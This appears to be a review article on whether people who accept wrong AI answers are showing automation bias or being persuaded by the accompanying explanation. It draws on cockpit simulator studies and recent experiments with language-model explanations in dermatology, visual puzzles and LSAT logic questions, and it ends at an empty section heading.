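# When AI Answers Argue for Themselves: Automation Bias or Persuasion?

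## Automation bias, persuasion and AI answers that come with reasons

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the available information. Persuasion is a change of belief or choice caused by a message. The two were easy to tell apart for a long time, because the machines people deferred to in cockpits and control rooms offered no arguments, and persuasive messages came from other people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce both an answer and text supporting it. When someone accepts a wrong answer from such a system, the cause may be deference to the machine, the effect of the text, or both. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance, whatever the cause.

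### Automation bias in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied flight-deck automation with NASA, gave automation bias its standard definition in 1996: the tendency to use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues kept the phrase and applied the term to the errors that result from the shortcut. Both definitions concern how a person came to act, so a wrong action alone does not establish the bias, because a pilot can check every instrument and still get it wrong.

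The errors come in two kinds, commission and omission. In Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, a commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without verifying it against other information, or in spite of other information that contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the failure to verify "weak" automation bias and the overriding of known evidence "strong" automation bias. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the machine missed it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot whose aircraft drifts off its altitude. No alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

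Accounts of automation bias often trace back to one simulated engine fire. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, put twelve airline crews through the same short-haul trip in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Some crews had the usual paper checklist, others had an electronic list on which they acknowledged each completed item, and the rest had an electronic list that sensed and marked completed items automatically. On the last leg, just after take-off, a fire warning flashed for nine seconds and went out. Both engines then lost power, the right one much more than the left, so a crew that shut down the left engine gave up the better one.

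Jovchevski and colleagues give the usual version of the result, that 75% of pilots followed the automated checklist's wrong advice to shut down an engine and 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) applies the 75% to crews using the self-sensing checklist. But only four crews used each type of checklist, so the percentages represent three crews and one crew, and a difference of two crews could easily be chance.

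The crews' behavior before the decision is better evidence of the mechanism than the count is. Crews that left both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) concluded that a checklist discourages information gathering when it encourages crews to rely on the list for the state of the aircraft instead of the aircraft's own systems. Relying on the list in this way is the replacement described in the 1996 definition, though the study observed only a few crews.

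Skitka reports firmer numbers from an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simplified simulator trials. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They relied on the aid too much in these cases even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly more often than those without it.

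In another simulator study, pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine, although the same pilots stated on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not sufficient to diagnose a fire. The message was a bare cue, a machine output that states a verdict, alarm or recommendation without giving reasons, so it contained no argument that could have persuaded the pilots to abandon their own rule. Fear of ignoring a real fire may have played a part, but they most likely acted because the machine had reported one. Cue deference means accepting an answer because a machine gave it, without weighing reasons for it.

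Automation bias is now often defined more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Under this definition, a person who reads a machine's argument carefully, finds it convincing and turns out to be wrong may show automation bias just as much as a pilot who obeys an indicator light. The looser definition is suited to counting accidents. It is less useful for explaining why a particular person believed a particular answer because, unlike the 1996 definition, it does not separate being convinced by an argument from simply obeying a signal.

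### Persuasion in a broad and a narrow sense

In the broad sense, persuasion is any change of mind that a message causes. In the narrow sense, the sender must also intend the change. A lawyer whose closing speech wins over a juror persuades in both senses. If someone on a train overhears a stranger complain about a restaurant and cancels a booking there, that is persuasion only in the broad sense, because the stranger did not know anyone was listening and was not trying to change the listener's mind.

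In the broad sense of persuasion, most cases of cue deference are also cases of persuasion. An alarm is a message, so a pilot who comes to believe there is a fire because a warning appeared has changed their mind because of a message. The answer to "automation bias or persuasion?" is therefore often "both" in this sense. A finer, more useful distinction is between a person who accepts the verdict because a machine issued it and a person who accepts it because of what the accompanying text says in its favour.

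The question of persuasion mostly does not apply to omission errors, because a missing alert contains no argument. But when a chatbot writes that all is well, it states a verdict, and a user who acts on that verdict against other evidence commits an error of commission.

The narrow sense of persuasion raises the question of whether a language model aims at anything and, if it doesn't, whether the aims of the company that trained it count. People disagree about both, and the disagreement matters for blame and regulation. But we can describe what happened in the reader's mind without settling it, because a paragraph can convince a reader whether or not anyone or anything intended it to.

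### What comes with the verdict

A person with no medical training notices a mole on their forearm, photographs it and sends the picture to an AI system. The system returns the word "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and adds a fluent paragraph: one half of the mole does not match the other, the border is ragged, and doctors treat both as warning signs. The person believes it. The mole is harmless. (The case is invented, but its setting comes from a dermatology experiment.)

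This output begins with the answer. If the system had returned only "melanoma", then like the pilots with the false fire message, the person would have had a cue without reasons and been free to follow it or look further.

The output also expresses confidence, whether as a percentage, a phrase such as "almost certainly", or a flat statement with no hedge. This confidence bears on how far to trust the answer, but it gives no information about the mole. It can also mislead, because the wording can be more or less firm than the system's accuracy warrants. A reader who believes "almost certainly melanoma" more readily than "possibly melanoma" has responded to more than the bare verdict, but still hasn't considered any reasons for it.

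The paragraph on asymmetry and border is the explanation, the text that an AI system supplies to support its own answer. The reader can check it by looking at the forearm, which isn't possible with the verdict or the confidence. The explanation gives a reason to believe the answer, but it may not describe how the model reached that answer. A language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, by continuing what is already there with likely words. After "melanoma", a passage on asymmetry and border is likely whatever features of the photograph led to the verdict. Reasoning that the model generates before its answer can shape that answer, but it can also leave out the feature that decided it.

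Finally, there is whatever the system adds when the person questions it. If the person objects that the mole has been there since childhood, the system may withdraw its verdict, or it may reply, correctly, that melanoma can develop in an old mole, which addresses the doubt directly. A pilot who doubted a cockpit warning light could only check the other instruments, because the light could not respond. Since a chatbot can, a sceptical user who keeps questioning it may see more arguments for a wrong answer than a credulous user does.

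The explanation makes the 1996 definition hard to apply. Automation bias means using a cue instead of seeking information, but a person who reads the paragraph and then inspects the mole has sought some information and processed it. However, the gauges in Skitka's experiment were independent of the aid and could contradict it, whereas the paragraph comes from the same system as the verdict. If a shadow in the photograph made the border look ragged, the error is likely to affect both, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the verdict is correct. The description may even be accurate and the conclusion false, because many harmless moles are lopsided.

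### The verdict or the paragraph

The conduct of the person with the mole does not show why they believed the diagnosis. They may have read "melanoma", accepted it because the machine that produced it had a reputation for such diagnoses, and skimmed the rest. That is cue deference, and the explanation played no part in it. Or they may have doubted the diagnosis until they read about the border, looked at their arm and saw a ragged edge. In that case the text persuaded them, at least in the broad sense, and they might have reached the same belief from the same paragraph in a leaflet.

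The person may also have read the paragraph without weighing it and got the impression that anything so smooth and so full of medical terms must be right. The text then made a difference, since the bare word would not have been enough, but only as a cue. This person examined little, like the pilots, but responded to the text, like the reader of the leaflet. Any method of classification has to account for such cases.

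The right remedy depends on whether people accept an answer because of the verdict or because of the explanation. Suppose the makers of the system want fewer people to accept false diagnoses of melanoma. If people accept them because of the verdict alone, deleting the explanation will change nothing. A better plan is to bring in information from outside the system's answer, for instance by asking users to describe the mole before they see any answer, or by telling them how often the system's melanoma diagnoses are wrong.

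The same error rate may do little to help someone whom the paragraph convinced, because they believe they are relying on the border they saw and not on the machine. They need to know that ragged, lopsided moles are often harmless, which would weaken the inference, or to get the opinion of someone who can examine the skin and judge the signs together.

A remedy for the wrong cause can do harm as well as waste effort. Advising users to read the explanation carefully, when they tend to accept the verdict and ignore the explanation, exposes them to a bad argument they would otherwise have skipped. Removing explanations to protect the users they mislead takes away the only part of the output that a careful user could have compared with the mole.

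It is still sensible to show a suspicious mole to a doctor, even on weak evidence. The false belief in this case leads to some days of fear and perhaps a needless biopsy. But a person can come to accept the system's answer in the same ways when it calls a real melanoma harmless and adds an equally fluent paragraph on its even colour and smooth edge, and then they may never make the appointment.

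## Checking whether an accepted answer fits the definition of automation bias

The 1996 definition raises two questions about any accepted answer. Was there an automated cue? Did the person use it in place of a search for information? The definition does not mention contrary evidence, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the concept requires it, so a third question is whether evidence against the answer was within reach. They compare two pilots who follow the same wrong instruction from an automated navigation system. The pilot whose flight instruments visibly disagree with the instruction may be showing automation bias. The pilot who has no contradictory evidence available makes the same error without the bias.

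An answer fits the definition only if all three replies are yes. An explanation makes each of them harder to give.

### Putting the questions to the mole

The person with the mole received an automated cue, the word "melanoma". It is less clear whether the paragraph on asymmetry and border is also part of the cue. One could count the whole output, since the system produced all of it and the person did nothing to obtain any part. Or one could count only the verdict and treat the paragraph as information, like a page in a medical handbook.

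Someone who reads the AI's paragraph closely and stops there has let the cue replace a search if the paragraph counts as part of the cue, but has searched if it counts as information. The 1996 wording does not settle which it is, because it described cues like cockpit alarms, which had no accompanying text.

A workable test of whether a person searched for information is whether anything they consulted could have counted against the verdict. Inspecting the mole on the forearm counts as a search, since a smooth, even border would have been a reason for doubt. Reading the paragraph does not, because the system generated it to support the verdict and it could hardly have counted against it. The inspection is still a narrow search, because the paragraph mentions two features that both favour melanoma, and a person who checks only those will miss whatever it left out.

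The word "replacement" also implies a comparison with what the person would have done without the system. Skitka could make that comparison because half the students flew without the aid, but with the mole we have to guess. Accepting the answer replaced a search if the person would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, but not if they would have forgotten the mole by evening. In the second case, the answer may even have led them to examine their skin more closely than ever before.

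Researchers can measure searching directly when the evidence is on a screen. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of AI, recorded the time participants spent on each level of information, their clicks and the pages they visited. Such records show which pages someone opened but not whether they weighed the contents. With a chatbot, researchers would also have to separate time spent on outside evidence from time spent on the chatbot's own text, because reading a long explanation could otherwise be mistaken for checking it.

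Suppose the person's phone has a photograph from eight years ago in which the mole looks the same as it does now. Change over time is a common warning sign of melanoma, so an unchanged mole is some evidence against the diagnosis. The paragraph did not mention change, but a person who knew that it matters could have found this contrary evidence by checking their photographs.

Without the photograph, it is hard to name any accessible evidence that contradicts the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if the person could recognise it as contradictory with "optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise". A dermatologist using the same system should notice features that make the mole look harmless, but a person with no medical training could look at them and learn nothing. Evidence is also not accessible if it is technically available but unreasonably hard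 to get, for instance because of a heavy workload.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person who ignores contrary evidence may never have looked at it, or may have looked and given it too little weight. In Skitka's first experiment, students followed most of an aid's six wrong directives, but the experiment could not show which of these had happened. Only one student with the aid resisted all six directives, and 23.1% followed all six. Afterwards, all of them correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate, so they had no reason to think a gauge was broken.

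Another experiment in the same report tested ways to get people to check the aid's directives. Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Those told that they could verify the directives followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31. A group that also learned about the errors people make with automated aids followed 2.59, and only this group differed reliably from the others. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each directive. Students may have ignored the order to check, or checked and then discounted what they saw.

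Skitka therefore ran three scenario studies in which participants didn't have to look for any information. In one, 70 students imagined themselves as pilots in a version of the simulated engine fire. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. After confirming that they understood the conflict, the students chose 18 times which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between choices, as did the distance to the nearest airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. The design balanced the two sources, so a student who cared only about reliability would average about zero.

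The other scenarios concerned a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about oil pressure (69 students) and a nuclear reactor with a possible coolant failure (61 students). The average scores were 0.01 for the airplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, none distinguishable from zero. In the airplane scenario, most students followed the more reliable source when there was one, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check other sources, not because they check them and then discount them.

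The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scenarios show what people do when they are given both readings, each with a percentage. They do not show where the students in the simulator were looking, and a student could have glanced at a gauge without taking it in. The averages also hide differences between people. In the airplane scenario, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, and the two groups cancelled out in the average.

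The scenarios also suggested a rival explanation for some of the simulator errors. The aid's wrong directives had always called for an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing. When Skitka varied which source called for action, students tended to side with that source. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when the computer recommended a shutdown and 0.38 towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one. Some of the students who obeyed the aid in the simulator may have done so because they preferred acting to doing nothing. Similarly, a person told that a mole is melanoma may see a doctor without quite believing the diagnosis. A preference for action cannot explain why someone accepts the answer that a mole is harmless, because that answer calls for no action.

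### Shortcut and overtrust

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. On the shortcut account, which they call "cognitive-heuristic", people follow a cue because they tend to avoid the effort of checking, whether or not they think the machine is especially good. On the overtrust account, people follow the cue because its reputation or their own good experience with it has led them to trust the system more than its performance warrants.

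Skitka's first experiment gives each account some support. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59), as we would expect from overtrust. So did students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.66), which fits the shortcut account better. But the students answered these questions after the trials, and those who had relied on the aid may have adopted beliefs that justified doing so. And since the students underestimated the aid's reliability, they gave it too much weight only relative to the gauges, which they knew to be perfect.

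Both accounts may be right under different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's other work found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the relevant information was easy to get. When it was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, also treats attention as central. For someone with a mole and no medical training, good information is hard to get, so unwillingness to make the effort may explain more than faith in the machine does.

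The weak and strong forms of automation bias correspond roughly to these accounts. Saving effort is enough to explain the weak form, but it doesn't explain the strong form well, in which the person has already done the checking.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors.

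There is less evidence for the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues take their main example from Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts abandoned their own judgment for a contradictory recommendation. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with an error in the other 38, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong automation bias.

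Jovchevski and colleagues count trust as excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. This is their reply to the possible objection that an expert who is unsure of an estimate can reasonably defer to a system with a good record. Their definition is right, but it doesn't show that each of the 38 errors came from excessive trust. Reasonable deference to a good system will sometimes produce an error too, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

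Their invented case of a loan officer is a clearer example. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with such incomes, but accepts the label anyway, citing the system's good record. This deference is biased because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant.

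A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is stronger evidence than the pathology study. Players judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as an AI's. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These players had formed a judgment from the evidence, and many acted against that judgment after receiving advice labelled as an AI's.

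### Which form a reader of an explanation can show

Readers of a persuasive explanation can clearly show the weak form. The person with the holiday photograph reads the explanation, feels the matter is settled and never opens the photograph. The explanation may even make this more likely, if reading reasons feels like checking.

The strong form is harder to check. Suppose the person opens the photograph, sees that the mole has not changed, and still believes the diagnosis. They may think the machine must know better. Jovchevski and colleagues call this epistemic deference, which means treating a judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. But suppose the person mentions the photograph to the system, it replies that some melanomas grow very slowly, and they find this a good answer. They have then weighed the contrary evidence, perhaps badly, and set it aside for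 a reason. They consulted the evidence and overrode it, so their conduct matches the strong form, but deference does not explain it.

When a machine gives a cue without reasons and someone follows it despite knowing evidence against it, an observer can reasonably infer that the person deferred to the machine, because it offered nothing else to go on. If the machine also gives reasons for setting that evidence aside, the observer can no longer infer this, because the person may have found the reasons convincing.

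A layperson without the photograph or any other contrary evidence they could recognise shows neither form. This is odd, because it means the people who know least, and who may defer most completely, fall outside the definition. They can still show cue deference, which does not depend on contrary evidence.

One could reply that contrary evidence is always within a layperson's reach, because they can ask a doctor. Whether it is reasonable to expect them to book an appointment depends on the stakes, and for a suspected cancer it usually is. A person who believes a verdict of "melanoma" and books an appointment is using the cue to start a search for evidence, but a person who believes "harmless" and stays at home has let the cue replace that search. If a doctor would have found the cancer, there is a good case for calling the second response weak automation bias.

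### From trained operators to chatbot users

Most of this evidence comes from people using narrow systems for a set task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Skitka's aid announced events and recommended responses, but the students had their own gauges and pressed the buttons themselves.

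Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Their last stage is specifying an action, which a chatbot can do by recommending a biopsy, even though the patient has to arrange it. The claim fits some uses better than others. The person with the mole acquired part of the information themselves by taking the photograph. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit may get the legal rules, their application to the case and the advice from the same source. That conversation has no equivalent of the gauges, so the user has to look outside it for contrary evidence.

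Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the classic findings persist, intensify or change with generative AI. One such finding is the "lumberjack effect": the more of a task automation has taken over, the worse people do when it fails. Pak and colleagues argue that researchers established these effects only in trained operators working in bounded domains. For automation bias, the point about training is overstated. Skitka's participants were undergraduates given verbal instructions and two five-minute practice runs, and Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that both naive and expert participants showed the bias.

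The point about bounded domains is stronger. The students had four gauges and a map that they knew were always right. A chatbot user may ask about a mole and then a lease, and often does not know where to find a reliable check. The user may fail to check an answer for that reason, and not only to save effort.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, in *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), see more continuity between generative AI and earlier automation. They argue that researchers have observed similar problems in fields such as aviation and automated driving for over three decades. Generative AI moves users from producing work to evaluating it, often with little of the context they need, much as earlier automation turned operators into supervisors.

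Experiments with clinicians suggest that at least the errors carry over. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

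It is less certain that the mechanism is the same. Skitka's students most likely made mistakes because they did not look at the gauges. A physician who drops a correct diagnosis after talking to a language model may also have stopped looking at the case, or may have reread the patient's results with the model's argument in mind and interpreted them differently.

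## Measuring what an explanation adds to the bare answer

Researchers can separate the effect of a language model's answer from the effect of its explanation by giving some people the answer alone and others both. If people accept wrong answers more often when they also see an explanation, the difference is the effect of the explanation.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

The full comparison has three groups. One does a task without AI, another sees only the AI's answers, and the third sees the same answers with explanations. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the answers, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the explanations. Everything else has to stay the same, including which of the AI's answers are wrong, because some errors are easier to catch than others.

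Average accuracy can completely hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose an AI system is right about 80% of moles, and that adding explanations makes people follow its right answers 10 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 40 points more often. Accuracy rises by 8 points because of the right answers (0.8 × 10) and falls by 8 because of the wrong ones (0.2 × 40), so the average stays the same even though people now catch far fewer of the system's mistakes.

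*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment comparing AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by more or less persuasive text. The text made people rely on the AI somewhat more but left their overall accuracy about the same. Gains and losses in accuracy may have cancelled out, or reliance may have risen too little to matter, and the average is consistent with either explanation.

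When the AI's answer is wrong, the usual score is error recovery, which means rejecting that answer and giving the right one. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer recovers automatically if there are only two options. With eight options, a person can see that the AI is wrong and still choose another wrong answer, so a low recovery rate may reflect a hard task as well as deference to the AI.

Researchers can also show the parts of the output to the same person in stages, rather than comparing separate groups. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and may revise, then sees the explanation and may revise again. This shows when each person changed their mind. However, someone who has already answered twice may be reluctant to revise again, so the design may understate the effect of an explanation that arrives with the answer, as a chatbot's does.

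Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Designers of AI systems had long expected explanations to help people catch errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* says researchers had found in paper after paper that explanations did not reduce overreliance.

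Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that the result depends on effort. In their maze experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check than to work out. Neither team used explanations written by a chatbot.

### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 623 people who had no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The researchers taught participants the common warning signs of melanoma and asked them to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about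 ten and wrong about two.

Participants saw the AI's output in one of four forms. The basic form gave the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Each of the others added a heat map of the image regions that influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers passed each one, right or wrong, to GPT-4V with an instruction to explain it from the image. The text was therefore a case for a diagnosis already made. The researchers asked for short bullet points listing only criteria the model was certain of, and they acknowledge that this prompt may have made the tone more confident. GPT-4V rarely described signs that were not there. More often, it cited real criteria for melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see, such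 as asymmetry in an unusual but harmless mole.

The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy with each form of AI output, in percentage points, compared with judging without AI.

| Form of AI output | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

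Most of the harm from wrong answers occurred even without a written explanation. People lost 14.6 points with the basic form, which is 69% of the 21.1 points lost with a written explanation. The extra harm from the explanation is also less certain than it appears in the table. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3 (p = .035).

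Whether the explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the basic form, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right with probability p, the net effect of adding the text is 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p), or 11.3p − 6.5, which is positive when p is above about 57.5%. The AI in the experiment was right 83.3% of the time, so the net gain was 2.9 points, though the researchers found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between the four forms.

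A similar calculation gives the accuracy the AI needs before showing people its answer helps at all. The basic form improves on unaided judgment only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time, and the written explanation only above about 61%. Both thresholds are above 57.5%, so on these figures any system accurate enough to be worth consulting is also accurate enough for explanations to raise average accuracy, even though they make its errors harder to catch.

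The calculation assumes that the gains and losses would stay the same if the system's accuracy changed. They probably wouldn't, because people who notice frequent mistakes may stop following the AI, and a worse system may make more obvious mistakes. The calculation also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, so a clinic that mainly wants to avoid missed cancers would have to count the two kinds of error separately.

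The basic form also included the model's confidence, so it was not quite a bare cue. A high confidence figure may have made people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and a low one less likely. The 14.6 points therefore measure the harm from a diagnosis shown with a confidence figure, and the diagnosis alone might have done more or less harm.

In every row of the table, wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, making the same observation. This doesn't necessarily mean people found wrong advice more convincing, because they had more accuracy to lose than to gain. They judged about 70% of the images correctly without AI. If that rate was the same for the images the AI got right and those it got wrong, right advice could add at most 30 points,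 while wrong advice could take away as many as 70. With a written explanation, people gained 13.4 of the possible 30 points and lost 21.1 of the possible 70, so they may have been more willing to follow the AI when it was right.

### Physicians, and seeing the AI first

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming a skin disease from a photograph by typing in their own diagnoses instead of choosing between two options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The basic form of advice helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), although a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = .268). Wrong advice in any form made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy.

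The researchers attribute this resilience to expertise. They suggest that a layperson uses the explanation to form a belief, while a physician checks it against a diagnosis already in mind. That may be true, but the accuracy scores are poor evidence for it. Physicians who start at 11.5% have very little accuracy to lose, and one who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has deferred without becoming less accurate. The physicians' own diagnoses also seem a weak safeguard on this task, since about eight in nine were wrong.

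To allow for the difficulty, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and compared the share of "deferential" participants in each group, meaning those who were right only on images the AI got right. The share was higher among the students, which fits the view that expertise protects people.

But this measure is coarse when each person sees only two or three wrong answers. A layperson who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has about a 9% chance of misjudging both of two given images, if the mistakes are independent. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the chance is 16%. Less skilled people will therefore look deferential more often even if they ignore the AI. This may partly explain why deferential laypeople had been less accurate without AI than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), and it weakens the comparison between students and physicians.

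Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each diagnosis) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none.

Xu and colleagues also varied the order in which participants saw the AI's output. Some judged each image before seeing the output. Others saw the output along with the image, then reconsidered with the output hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for laypeople or physicians. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but after the researchers controlled for other differences, this gap could have been due to chance. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI came first.

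The researchers interpret the increase as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A physician who reads about a feature before examining the photograph may look for that feature and overlook the rest. This supports having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's, though the similar final accuracy weakens the case.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Staged reveal separates the effect of an AI's answer from that of an explanation within a single decision. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 27 master's students, who solved puzzles made of a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose the missing panel from eight options, first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heat map for some puzzles and text from Claude,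 Anthropic's language model, for others.

Accuracy was 37.0% when the students worked alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The accuracy gain came from the answer, and the explanation then only made the students more confident. These figures combine the text with the heat maps, so they don't isolate the effect of the text.

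Scoring the AI's right and wrong answers separately does not reveal a hidden effect. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change well within chance. A study of 27 people could miss a modest effect, but there is no sign that explanations led students into errors that the verdict had not already caused.

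The students were also selective about following the bare verdict. Before they saw any explanation, when the AI disagreed with their own answer, those who had been least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and those who had been most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Someone who switches when unsure is still deferring to the machine, but they have taken their own doubt into account.

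Cohen and colleagues then divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The AI was right about six and wrong about four. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, those who saw only its answers solved 53.5%, and those who also saw written explanations solved 57.0%. The group with written explanations recovered from the AI's errors least often, in 13 of 80 opportunities (16.2%). A group that saw the probability the model assigned to each option recovered most often, at 37.5%.

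In the first version of their paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen and colleagues concluded from these studies that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate, and that on the puzzles the explanations substantially suppress error recovery. The revised version drops that claim. It reports that the differences in recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055) and concludes that no form of support was best across tasks.

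The comparison also calls for caution because the two groups may have seen different errors, some of which may have been easier to spot. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, the researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each condition. Claude produced all the answers in the group with written explanations, but only half of those in the answer-only group.

Language-model explanations did much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right about six of them. The table shows how often the students solved the questions, agreed with the AI when it was right, and recovered when it was wrong.

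| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's text, students followed right answers more often and also caught more wrong ones, so no break-even calculation is needed. They were also more accurate than the AI on its own, which was right 60% of the time. The gain in accuracy is large, but the gain in catching wrong answers is harder to assess because Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for both, presumably one of them by mistake.

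In the logic study, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the argument. When the AI chose the wrong option, the student could still read about the right one and compare the two. In the mole experiment, the prompt asked only for reasons in favour of the given diagnosis. The contrast suggests that explanations help people catch errors when they cover the alternatives, but it can't establish this because the studies also differed in task, model and participants.

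### Screening entries to a competition

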